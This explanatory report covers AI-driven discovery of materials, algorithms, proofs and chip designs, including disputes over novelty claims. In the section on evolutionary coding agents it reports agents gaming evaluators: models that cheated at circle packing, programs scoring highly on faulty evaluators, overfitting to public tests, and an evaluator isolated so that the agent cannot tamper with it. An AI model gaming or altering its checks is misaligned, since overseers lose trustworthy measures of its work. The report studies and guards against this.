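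Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025) warn in *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* that a model that predicts formation energy accurately may still predict stability poorly. An earlier version of that work, *Matbench Discovery*, explains that most materials lie close to the hull, where a slight error can make an unstable crystal look like a discovery.

The hull is also a poor guide to what can exist. It describes perfect crystals at absolute zero, and materials above it can last. Diamond lies slightly above graphite but shows no sign of turning into it. Researchers therefore accept candidates some way above the hull, though they differ on how far. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) sets the limit at about 0.1 eV per atom, because a form of hafnium oxide with valuable electrical properties typically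 lies 0.05 eV per atom above the most stable form.

### Proposing crystals

Proposals became plentiful with GNoME, a search loop built at Google DeepMind and presented in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner et al., 2023). It generated more than a billion candidates by altering known crystals, mainly by swapping some of their elements for others. A neural network trained on about 69,000 materials served as the surrogate model and predicted each candidate's energy. DFT then checked the promising ones, and its results became training data for the next round. The share of DFT-checked crystals that proved stable rose from under 6 per cent at the start to over 80 per cent after six rounds. A second version, which started from only a chemical formula, reached 33 per cent, compared with 1 per cent in earlier work.

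GNoME found 2.2 million structures below the convex hull of the databases it started from, meaning that their calculated energy was lower than that of any combination of known materials with the same overall composition. Most were less stable than combinations that included other new structures, which left 381,000 on the updated hull. Chemists and earlier computer searches had found about 48,000 stable materials.

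Other laboratories had independently made crystals whose structures matched 736 of GNoME's proposals, which is reasonable evidence that the proposals are realistic. These matches are about 0.2 per cent of the 381,000 proposals, but that figure is not a success rate, because nobody had tried to make the great majority. DeepMind's announcement, Merchant and Cubuk's *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (2023), called all the proposed materials "discovered".

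GNoME lists crystals that should be stable, and people then search the list for useful ones. MatterGen, a Microsoft system, does inverse design, which means it starts from the desired property and generates crystals to match. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, trained it by diffusion. They scrambled 607,683 calculated crystal structures in small steps by hiding which element sat where, shifting the atoms and distorting the repeating box that holds them. A neural network learned to undo each step. Starting from a fully scrambled structure, the network produces a new crystal. Further training on crystals with a known property, such as stiffness, lets users request a particular value.

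In a test on very stiff materials, MatterGen found 106 structures above the stiffness threshold with a limit of 180 DFT calculations, while screening a list of existing candidates found 40. Of 1,024 crystals MatterGen generated, 75 per cent lay within 0.1 eV per atom of the convex hull, and 3 per cent lay below it.

Older methods remain competitive. *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* compares four generative techniques with ion exchange, which replaces one charged atom in a known compound with a similar one. Ion exchange was better at finding new stable materials, but many of them closely resembled known compounds. The generative models were better at proposing unfamiliar frameworks. These results suggest a trade-off between reliability and novelty, which makes the number of stable crystals a questionable measure of invention.

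### Making them

Chemists may know that a crystal lies on the convex hull, and so should be stable, without knowing how to make it. They usually grind powders together and heat them, and the choice of powders and temperature determines whether the target forms or another compound forms first and remains. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, uses robots to do this work. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the lab spent 17 days trying to make 57 target compounds.

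Software picked compounds that lay on or within 0.01 eV of the hull and would survive in air, and the team kept those with readily available ingredients. A model trained on 33,343 published procedures proposed up to five recipes for each target by analogy with similar compounds, much as a chemist would. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, baked them for four hours, ground the product and X-rayed it. If the target made up less than half of the product, a second algorithm revised the recipe.

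The second algorithm assumes that solids react two at a time and that a reaction that releases little energy will stall. Attempts to make one target, a calcium iron phosphate, stalled at two intermediate compounds because turning them into the target would release only 0.008 eV per atom. The algorithm found a route through a different intermediate that would release 0.077 eV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70 per cent.

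By the paper's current count, the A-Lab made 36 of the 57 targets. Only 30 per cent of its 353 recipes worked, and most of the successful ones came from the model that imitated published chemistry. Slow reactions accounted for 11 of the 17 outright failures. The team obtained two more targets by regrinding some of these samples by hand and heating them further, ordinary bench techniques that the robots could not yet use. Energy above the hull, the score that programs optimise, showed no clear link with success, so among crystals that all score well, it is little help in predicting which ones a laboratory can make.

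The Microsoft team used MatterGen to generate 8,192 candidate materials for each of four levels of stiffness, and software cut the total to 75. Experts chose four for people to try making in the laboratory, and one of the four attempts succeeded.

### Finding out what came out of the furnace

Chemists identify a crystal by sending X-rays through a powdered sample. The layers of atoms scatter the X-rays into a characteristic pattern of peaks. If the sample contains several compounds, their patterns overlap. An analyst adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one, but different crystals can have nearly the same pattern.

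The A-Lab team reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in the abstract of its paper, first published as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. Within months, chemists at Princeton and University College London had reviewed the X-ray data for those 41 and for two more that the team had made with human help. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that none of the 43 was new. They argued that the automated analysis had misidentified most of the products and that the few it identified correctly were already known.

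Much of the trouble came from disorder, which DFT handles badly. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride can form a mixed crystal in which sodium and potassium atoms occupy the same kind of site at random. A DFT calculation needs a definite atom on each site, so databases tend to represent such a mixture as a regular pattern of the two, which looks like an undiscovered compound. When a laboratory tries to make it, the atoms mix at random and the result is the known mixture. Leeman and colleagues judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known mixtures of this kind, and noticed similar cases in the small part of GNoME's list that they examined.

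Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team replied in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the laboratory's prediction software, not necessarily new to science. They had reanalysed the patterns by hand and stood by 36 of 40 identifications, with the other four inconclusive. They dropped one further compound because it had been in the training data, and removed the word "novel" from the paper's title.

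The reply drops the claim of novelty, but the two sides still disagree about what counts as making the target. The corrected paper counts a disordered version as a success, while the critics consider a disordered version of a known material to be the same material. The critics' standard is the relevant one for deciding whether AI invents, and by that standard the A-Lab's 2023 run showed that robots can do a great deal of routine chemistry.

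The same difficulty arose in 2026 with the single material made to test MatterGen. Zeni and colleagues had asked the model for a material with a bulk modulus (resistance to squeezing) of 200 gigapascals (GPa), which would shrink by about half a per cent under a pressure of 1 GPa. The crystal, a tantalum chromium oxide (TaCr₂O₆), had a calculated value of 222 GPa. They pressed a fine tip into the sample four times and estimated 158 GPa on average and 169 GPa at most. They took 169 GPa as the best estimate because the sample was pressed powder and probably contained gaps that made it seem softer. They therefore reported a result within 20 per cent of the target, although the average was 21 per cent below it.

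More seriously, Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, showed that the material has the same structure as a tantalum chromium oxide first reported in 1971, which was in MatterGen's own data. Juelsholt also found that the published analysis had assumed that the atoms do not vibrate at all, which is physically impossible. Correcting this brought the sample's calculated composition even closer to that of the old compound. The old compound has a bulk modulus of 181 GPa, which is closer to the requested 200 GPa than any value obtained for the new sample.

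Nobody had reported the exact proportions that MatterGen proposed, and Juelsholt acknowledges that exact proportions can matter. But tantalum and chromium oxides mix over a wide range, and picking an untried point in that range is an easy way to predict an unrecorded material. Juelsholt could not find earlier reports of MatterGen's other published crystals, except for some disordered iron oxides. The case therefore shows a weakness in how the system checks for novelty, but it doesn't show that the system only repeats its training data.

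Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a co-author of the GNoME paper, founded Periodic Labs, which announced $300 million of funding in 2025. In September 2026 the company released its first product, Neon, a model of about a trillion parameters that interprets X-ray diffraction patterns, and Neon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the company's own benchmark, according to 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with Fedus. The company chose this product because, soon after its small laboratory started up, its scientists told Fedus that they could not make sense of all the data it produced.

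Fedus gave two reasons for building a laboratory. First, a computer can check a mathematical proof, but only an experiment can show whether an alloy cracks when hot. Second, published chemistry is poor training data. Papers leave out details that decide whether a synthesis works and hardly ever report failures, so a model trained on them learns almost entirely from successes.

### Putting them to use

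The best recent evidence that AI can find a new material with a chosen property comes from superconductors, which carry current without resistance below a critical temperature. *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* (赵广立, 2026) describes ElementsClaw, an AI agent from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, Renmin University and Alibaba's research arm. The agent screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 hours of processor time and identified 68,000 likely superconductors. The team made four new ones and confirmed that they superconduct.

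The agent found the four superconductors in different ways. One was already in a database but had been overlooked. Another was listed there with the wrong structure, which the agent corrected. The agent derived a third by analogy with a similar compound and generated only one, HfZrRe₄, from scratch. All four are closely related compounds of rhenium with hafnium or zirconium. The highest critical temperature among them is 6.5 kelvin, or about −267°C, at which a magnet or cable needs liquid helium. *Naukowcy mają się cieszyć, czy bać?* (Łysoń, 2026) describes two more superconductors found with AI's help, compounds of ruthenium and boron with yttrium or lutetium, and likewise stresses that the algorithm did not replace the physicists. These are real discoveries, but none yet meets an engineering need, because known superconductors work at far higher temperatures.

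Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tested seven language models on finding an electrical insulator that carries heat away well, which chip makers want for stacking memory on top of processors. All seven found candidates that passed the calculations, from 1.3 per run for the weakest model to 4.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only one candidate, from GPT-5.6 Sol, had a plausible route to synthesis. The company is trying to make what it can. These models are no longer the strongest, and newer ones may do better at proposing ways to make their candidates.

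None of these projects reports a material that a manufacturer now uses. A sample that passes its first measurement still has to withstand years of heat, moisture and repeated loading, and a factory has to be able to make it by the tonne, or as a flawless film a few atoms thick. Zeni and colleagues note that a useful permanent magnet needs other properties besides the high magnetic density they targeted, including the right magnetic order and a suitable critical temperature.

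### The study that MIT disowned

For about six months, one paper seemed to show what happens when a company uses AI to propose new materials. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described 1,018 scientists in the materials laboratory of a large American firm, which had supposedly given an AI tool to randomly chosen teams at different times. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44 per cent more materials, filed 39 per cent more patents and produced 17 per cent more new product prototypes.

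Its most quoted result was that the AI had taken over 57 per cent of the work of generating ideas, while the scientists spent their time judging its suggestions instead. The best scientists nearly doubled their output, but the weakest third gained little. Most of the scientists said they enjoyed the job less. Newspapers and economists cited the paper widely as evidence that AI will automate creative work first. Those who praised it included the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whose 2003 theory had held that computers could not do creative work.

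In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin or reliability of the data or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the public server where Toner-Rodgers had posted it. Acemoglu and Autor also disowned the findings. MIT gave few details, citing student privacy laws, so exactly what was wrong is not publicly known. The 57 per cent figure and the paper's other figures are not evidence, and later arguments that rely on them need other support.

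Without Toner-Rodgers, the case against the view that AI will master novel engineering design last is a good deal weaker. GNoME, MatterGen and ElementsClaw show that programs can propose crystals, and those results don't depend on Toner-Rodgers, but they come from research teams demonstrating their own systems. Toner-Rodgers seemed to supply the missing comparison by following ordinary industrial scientists, with and without AI, from idea to patent and prototype. Nothing else described here measures how much of the inventive work AI has taken over in a working laboratory, or whether the extra proposals lead to extra products. The paper's account may still turn out to be roughly right, but it is now a hypothesis.

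### Where the work piles up

Of the four steps, proposing materials is the most automated and is far ahead of the rest. In 2023 the A-Lab worked through 57 targets in 17 days. At that rate, trying all 381,000 of GNoME's stable crystals would take about 310 years. The robots also can't handle all of them, and the A-Lab avoided toxic and very rare elements and anything that reacts with air.

Making materials is partly automated and getting faster. Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) reports that the A-Lab now works at about 100 times the speed of a human researcher. Characterising materials looked automated in 2023, but the claims failed at that step, and Neon is an attempt to fix it. Simulation, which often stands in for early testing, is also being automated. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new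 materials* (2026) describes agents that run complex simulations of materials from start to finish. Qualifying materials has changed least and limits progress most, because DFT can quickly check whether a crystal should be stable, but there is no comparable check on whether it will last ten years in a battery.

So in materials the expected order has partly reversed. Software proposed hundreds of thousands of candidate crystals before robots could reliably regrind a powder or software could identify one. The reversal is narrower than the headlines of 2023 suggested, because the proposals came without a proposed use and the most publicised ones were often essentially known materials. At the A-Lab, according to Sisson, robots now work through the night, a graduate student logs in remotely when a rack jams, and people still set the research direction and verify the results.

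## Algorithms and proofs found by AI

A computer can propose an algorithm, which is a step-by-step procedure for computing something, then run it and measure how well it did. The whole search can therefore happen in software, whereas a chemist has to make a new crystal in a furnace to find out whether it can exist. An algorithm can also be an engineering design if it meets a need, such as deciding which machine in a data centre should do which job.

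The main tool for finding algorithms with AI is the evolutionary coding agent, a search loop in which a language model proposes changes to a program and an evaluator selects among them. Google DeepMind announced the best-known one, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025.

### How an evolutionary coding agent works

A standard test problem is to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that their radii add up to as much as possible. People write the evaluator, which reads two coordinates and a radius for each circle, checks that every circle lies inside the square and that no two overlap, and returns the sum of the radii. They also write a starting program that prints some legal arrangement, however poor. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes the loop that follows.

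1. The software picks a parent program from an archive of earlier attempts, favouring high scores.
2. It puts the parent's code, the problem description and some instructions into a prompt.
3. A language model replies with an edit to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores its output.
5. The software stores the program and its score in the archive, and the loop starts again.

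This happens hundreds or thousands of times. If the software always picked the top-scoring program as the parent, it would soon be producing only small variations on one early success. AlphaEvolve therefore keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands, and occasionally copies the best ones from one island to another.

NASA's antenna program also evolved its designs, but it changed them at random. A language model is trained on a great deal of code and can make a change that a programmer might make, such as replacing one optimisation method with another. The loop also evolves the program that produces an arrangement of circles rather than the arrangement itself, so an improvement can be a better search method.

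The method goes back to FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023. FunSearch changed one function in a program and left the rest as people had written it. It found record-breaking cap sets, collections of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three in a line. AlphaEvolve can edit whole codebases. It uses a fast Gemini model to try many ideas and a stronger one for more considered suggestions.

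Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports tests of the AI system of the same name on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The system matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of them, improved on it in 20 per cent, and did worse in about 5 per cent. Most of the problems took people a few hours each to set up.

### Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

AlphaEvolve's most famous result concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying them takes up much of the computing in simulations and in AI itself. For two 2×2 matrices A and B, the textbook method needs eight multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

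- p1 = a11 × (b12 − b22)
- p2 = (a11 + a12) × b22
- p3 = (a21 + a22) × b11
- p4 = (a12 − a22) × (b21 + b22)
- p5 = (a11 + a22) × (b11 + b22)
- p6 = a22 × (b21 − b11)
- p7 = (a21 − a11) × (b11 + b12)

The top row of the answer is then p5 + p4 − p2 + p6 and p1 + p2, and the bottom row is p3 + p6 and p5 + p7 + p1 − p3. For example, if A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the products p1 to p7 are −2, 24, 35, −30, 65, 8 and 22. The top left entry is 65 − 30 − 24 + 8 = 19, which matches the textbook calculation, 1×5 + 2×7.

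Saving one multiplication matters because the entries can themselves be matrices. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so Strassen's method needs seven block products, each of which takes seven multiplications, or 49 in all. The textbook method needs 64. The same trick works again on larger matrices. For 1,024 rows and columns, which is 4 multiplied by itself five times, the counts are:

- textbook method: 64^5, or about 1,074 million multiplications
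- Strassen's method: 49^5, or about 282 million
- a method with 48 multiplications per 4×4 step: 48^5, or about 255 million

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers, which can include a multiple of i, the square root of −1. People gave it the bare skeleton of a program that searches for such methods numerically, starting from rough values and repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the error. AlphaEvolve improved the program through 15 successive edits, which changed the optimiser, the starting values and the measure of error. The improved program then found the 48 products.

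Later work both improved the result and took away part of its claim to be first. The mathematician Igor Kaporin had announced a similar 48-multiplication method for complex numbers in 2024, as Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, point out. AlphaEvolve's version turned out to be the more useful one. As it stood, it was of little help with ordinary real numbers, because multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications. Dumas and colleagues removed the complex numbers by using a property of matrix products. For any invertible matrices U, V and W,

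(U⁻¹AV) × (V⁻¹BW) = U⁻¹(AB)W

because V and V⁻¹ cancel. Any method for multiplying matrices therefore has many disguised versions with the same number of multiplications, one for each choice of U, V and W. Dumas and colleagues found a choice that made every i disappear from AlphaEvolve's method. They also relay a 2026 finding that nobody can do the same to Kaporin's.

The new method still has a cost that the multiplication count hides, because it needs many more additions. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, cut the other operations (additions, subtractions and scalings) in each 4×4 step from 315 to 204. If T(n) is the total number of operations for n rows and the method runs all the way down to single numbers, then

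T(n) = 48 · T(n/4) + 204 · (n/4)²

which works out at about 7.375 × n^2.7925. The best-known variant of Strassen's method, with 15 additions per 2×2 step, takes about 6 × n^2.8074. The new method has the smaller exponent and so wins eventually, but for 1,024 rows it takes about 1,870 million operations against 1,690 million, or 11 per cent more. By these formulas it draws level at around a million rows. Dumas and colleagues have other versions, which first convert the matrices into a more convenient form. One of these takes about 1,660 million operations for 1,024 rows, slightly fewer than the 1,690 million. But the same kind of conversion also speeds up Strassen's method. It cuts the 6 in that formula to 5, while the lowest figure for the new method is about 5.67.

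The 48-multiplication method is a real mathematical discovery, but it has not yet made everyday software faster. People had been looking for such improvements for more than half a century. In Boden's terms it is exploration, because mathematicians since Strassen have described methods of this kind as lists of products, and AlphaEvolve's program found a shorter list.

### Algorithms in use

The deployed algorithms are less famous but closer to engineering. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account of the system's first year, describes uses that were not in the original announcement.

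| Use | What AlphaEvolve changed | Google's figure | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre scheduling | Rule for assigning jobs to machines | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing worldwide | 2025 |
| Training Gemini | Way of splitting a large matrix multiplication | That step runs 23% faster; training takes 1% less time | 2025 |
| AI chips | Arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication | None given | 2025 |
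| Cache replacement | Rule for what a small, fast memory should discard | Two days' work instead of months | 2026 |
| Spanner, a database | Rule for merging stored data | 20% less surplus writing to storage | 2026 |
| Power grids | Neural network that plans how to run a grid | Finds a workable plan over 88% of the time, up from 14% | 2026 |
| FM Logistic, a haulage customer | Delivery routes | 10.4% more efficient; over 15,000 km a year saved | 2026 |

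These are the developer's own figures, and the announcements don't give enough detail for an outsider to check them. The power-grid problem is to choose settings that meet demand cheaply without breaking any physical limit. The 88 per cent is the share of cases in which a neural network found settings that obeyed the limits. Google DeepMind doesn't name any grid operator that uses the network.

The scheduling rule is stronger evidence because it had already run in Google's data centres for over a year when the company announced it. It is also ordinary code that engineers can read and debug, which no one can do with the Princeton radio chips.

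Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called the chip circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the next generation of Google's AI processors. In its 2025 announcement, the company described a rewrite that removed unnecessary bits from a circuit that engineers had already heavily optimised. If Dean meant the same circuit, the novelty was in recognising that some bits were unnecessary, and the circuit still does the same job in much the same way. Most of the other entries in the table are also improved versions of existing components. Google has since applied AlphaEvolve to larger parts of a processor through a system called ArchAgent.

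*Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues, 2026), from the chip maker NVIDIA, came closer to novel engineering design. It describes an agent of this type that was built for radio engineering and given two tasks. One was to design an equaliser, which undoes the distortion a signal picks up on its way to the receiver. Engineers have studied that problem for years, but the agent's algorithms beat the best known ones and ran about 3.6 times faster than the strongest of them.

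The other task was to design a receiver that works without pilots. Pilots are known signals that a transmitter inserts so that the receiver can tell how the channel has distorted everything else. They use up capacity, so engineers would like to do without them, but the only receivers that worked without pilots were neural networks, whose workings are hard to follow. The agent produced the first explicit algorithms that perform as well as those networks. They meet a known need in a new way, and an engineer can read how they work. The tests were simulations, so nobody has yet shown that the receivers work over the air.

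### What the agents actually change

An agent may get a high score by inventing a new method, adjusting the numbers in an old one, or learning to game the evaluator, and the score alone doesn't show which it did. Only inventing a new method counts as novel design, so the difference matters when judging whether AI will master that task last.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs from start to finish, a dataset called EvoTrace. The runs used four publicly available frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve), five language models and 16 tasks. Six tasks were mathematical, such as circle packing, and ten came from contests run by AtCoder, a Japanese competitive programming site. Each run had 100 rounds, and together the runs produced 10,672 different programs.

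The researchers sorted the edits into nine types:

- hyperparameter tuning, which changes a number that controls the program, such as a step size
- local refinement
- architectural change, such as replacing a ring of 14 points with two rings of seven
- composition, which combines approaches
- efficiency
- bug fixes
- external dependency, which brings in an outside software library
- pruning
- refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does

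A language model labelled the edits, giving most of them more than one label. When people labelled 200 of the edits without seeing the model's answers, their labels were identical to the model's for 74.5 per cent of them.

Tuning was the most common type of edit, but not the most likely to raise the score. The odds of improvement were 1.55 times as high for edits that changed the program's architecture and 1.61 times as high for edits that made it more efficient. They were 3.58 times as high for edits that added an outside library, but that estimate rests on only 104 edits, and this was the only category the labelling model handled badly.

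The agents also often restored code they had deleted. In the median run, about 30 per cent of the lines the agent added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier, typically about five rounds before, and this share grew as the run went on in 118 of the 121 runs. Some of this repetition may be harmless, since a common line can return as part of a different idea. But most of the 100 rounds also went into branches that did not lead to the winning program, which was usually only four to six edits away from the starting program.

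AtCoder scores programs on public tests during a contest and on private tests afterwards, so the private tests can show whether a program was overfitted to the public ones. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the winning programs on the private tests, they found that two of the four frameworks had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's improvements gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 despite raising its public score.

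To find out how much of the gain came from tuning alone, the researchers took 36 programs from the middle of runs on the mathematical tasks and adjusted only the numbers in each, typically six, leaving its structure unchanged. They used Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses the results so far to guess which settings to try next, and allowed it just 24 calls to the evaluator per program. The tuned program beat the original in 22 cases, tied in eight and did worse in six. For 15 programs, they also compared the tuned version with the best program the agent reached by the end of its full run, and the tuned version did as well or better in 13. In the most extreme case, a problem about placing points so that they form no small triangles, the full run reached 0.521, while tuning a program from the middle of it reached 0.886.

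The agents do invent something, because tuning needed a program to start from and the agents wrote it. On mathematical problems, though, a much cheaper and older method can do much of what the agents do later in a run. A headline score therefore overstates how much new structure the agents found, unless the tuned score is reported beside it.

### How much the search method matters

The archives, islands and selection rules may matter less than their designers hoped. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. One method samples many independent programs from a language model and keeps the best. The other generates a batch, shows the model a few of the programs that ran, chosen at random, and generates another batch.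 Neither method favours high-scoring programs when choosing what to show the model.

Of the two simple methods, the one that generates programs independently matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the one that works in batches did so on six. The batch method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, probably with far less computing. On the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, however, AlphaEvolve had found 593, while both simple methods reached only 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. Each comparison used a single run of ShinkaEvolve, so luck could have changed a result.

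Human input beforehand made more difference. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert hints, such as that the best arrangement probably mixes circles of different sizes. It reached its published result in three of three runs with the hints and in one of three without them. On the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and every method in the comparison had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and all the methods reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large. The most important step was therefore taken by people, as it was when the Princeton group replaced coils and lines with a grid of tiles.

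A newer system, AgentDiscover (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, presented in October 2026), leaves more of the work to the model. A coding agent, rather than a fixed rule, chooses which earlier attempts to look up in a database. It also runs its own experiments, writes its own tools and decides what to try next. When it gets stuck, it records what it learned and a fresh copy takes over. As a reason to expect this approach to work better, *AgentDiscover* cites a comparison of 30 fixed search strategies in which none reliably beat a simple baseline and the full OpenEvolve recipe came last.

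AgentDiscover's programs would have placed first among the original competitors in seven past AtCoder contests. For five of those contests, the paper also counts entries submitted afterward, and the programs still ranked in the top five. On a task to write the fastest possible program for a simulated processor, AgentDiscover reached 960 cycles for $100, while the best older framework reached 1,098 with the same model and budget.

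These results are more consistent with the earlier finding than they seem. On the mathematical problems, AgentDiscover's lead was often tiny or absent. It tied on circle packing, and its record on one inequality was 1.50274, against 1.50282 for the next best system. Its lead was larger on some of the engineering tasks, such as scheduling database transactions, where it scored 4,651 and OpenEvolve scored 3,774. Perhaps solutions to the mathematical problems are already close to the limit their formulation allows, so every competent method reaches about the same result, while a better search can still improve results on the engineering tasks.

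Agents that search harder also find more faults in the evaluator. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that several evaluators from earlier research gave high scores to programs that did not solve the problem. On a signal-processing task, AgentDiscover scored 0.926 with the faulty evaluator and 0.795 with the corrected one. Ishibashi and colleagues saw the same problem in circle packing, where more capable models cheated more often, so they had a second agent inspect every program and reject those that cheated. AgentDiscover prevents tampering by keeping its evaluator on a separate server that the agent can't alter. A person still has to notice when the evaluator rewards the wrong thing, and the method works only on problems that can be scored automatically.

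### Proofs

Mathematical proofs once lacked such a score, because experts had to read a long proof to know whether it was right. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had sought to prove for decades, and computer checking made it possible to accept the proofs quickly. The proof that drew the most attention concerns the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem is whether the equations that describe flowing fluids can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that they can. A smooth fluid, starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force, can develop a vortex that shrinks and spins ever faster until the speed becomes infinite. This settles two of the institute's four versions of the problem, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its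 AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Up to 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its GPT-6 Astra model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a small, trusted program checks that each step follows from the ones before. A reader who accepts that program doesn't have to trust the agents or follow their reasoning, and only needs to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result on the day of the announcement. Credit for the proof is still in dispute, because the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent almost a year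 on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's own tools. OpenAI denies having seen their work but can't rule out that anonymised data from their sessions helped to improve its models.

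## Processors designed by AI agents

Unlike a proof in Lean, which is finished when the checking program accepts it, a processor has to be manufactured. But engineers do nearly all of the work before manufacturing in software, where agents can propose, simulate and correct designs much as they do with algorithms. The work includes both kinds of task that the forecasts distinguish: deciding how the machine will compute, and writing and checking the large amount of detailed code that follows from that decision. Agents attempted both in 2026, so the two can be compared within one field and a single year.

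### From architecture to silicon

According to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a report from the chip-design start-up Verkor, bringing a leading-edge chip to market costs well over $400 million and takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months. The work has five stages.

1. **Architecture.** Architects choose the instruction set, which is the list of commands the chip understands, and the machinery that carries the commands out.
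2. **Circuit description.** Engineers write code that states which values the chip's registers (its smallest stores) hold after each tick of the clock.
3. **Verification.** Engineers test that code against a trusted model of how the chip should behave. This often takes more than half of the money.
4. **Layout.** Software turns the code into logic gates, places them and wires them together. The result is a file of shapes that a factory can print.
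5. **Fabrication.** The factory makes the chip. One attempt can cost tens of millions of dollars, so nobody wants to find a bug at this point.

Ordinary software has done most chip layout for decades, though engineers still need a lot of skill to run it. So automation of chip design began with routine work, long before language models.

The clock makes the stages hard to separate. At 1.5 gigahertz a tick lasts two thirds of a nanosecond, and a signal has to get through any chain of gates between two registers within that time. The slowest chain, the critical path, limits the speed of the whole chip. Designers know its exact delay only after layout, so a choice made in the first stage may prove wrong in the fourth.

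### February: new rules for a cache

Main memory is slow, so a processor keeps copies of recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. When the cache is full, each new item replaces an old one, and a rule called a replacement policy determines which.

Suppose a cache has room for two items and a program reads A, B, C, A, B, C. The simplest common replacement policy discards the item used longest ago. It throws out A just before the program needs A again, then does the same with B and C, so the processor has to go to main memory all six times. Discarding the item whose next use is furthest away would let the processor serve two of the six reads from the cache. Future reads aren't available to a real chip, so the best policies predict them. Mockingjay, published in 2022, predicts from a program's past behaviour when it will need each item again.

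In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026), from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, had AlphaEvolve write new policies in search of a better one. They supplied Mockingjay's code as a starting point, notes on earlier policies and a processor simulator called ChampSim. They also chose the test programs and the score, which was the number of instructions the simulated processor finished per tick. They limited each policy to 48 kilobytes of extra storage.

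It worked for 18 days on 19 programs from SPEC 2006, a heavily studied benchmark, and beat Mockingjay by 0.9 per cent, which is close to the usual margin of improvement in this field. The new policy kept Mockingjay's predictions and added four mechanisms. One gives each item a small counter that rises when the program uses the item, which makes frequently used items harder to push out. Another makes the cache slower to admit new items when its miss rate is high. These two mechanisms produced most of the gain.

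The larger gain came from recordings of programs in Google's data centres. Mockingjay was 9.5 per cent slower on them than the simplest rule. The best existing policy for these programs, called SHiP, was 2.9 per cent faster than that rule. After two days the agent had a policy that was 8.2 per cent faster than the rule, 5.3 points ahead of SHiP. The agent had deleted the central parts of Mockingjay and arrived at something very close to SHiP. The main difference is that SHiP records whether an item was worth keeping only when the cache discards it, while the agent's version updates its record every time the program asks for something, so it adapts sooner.

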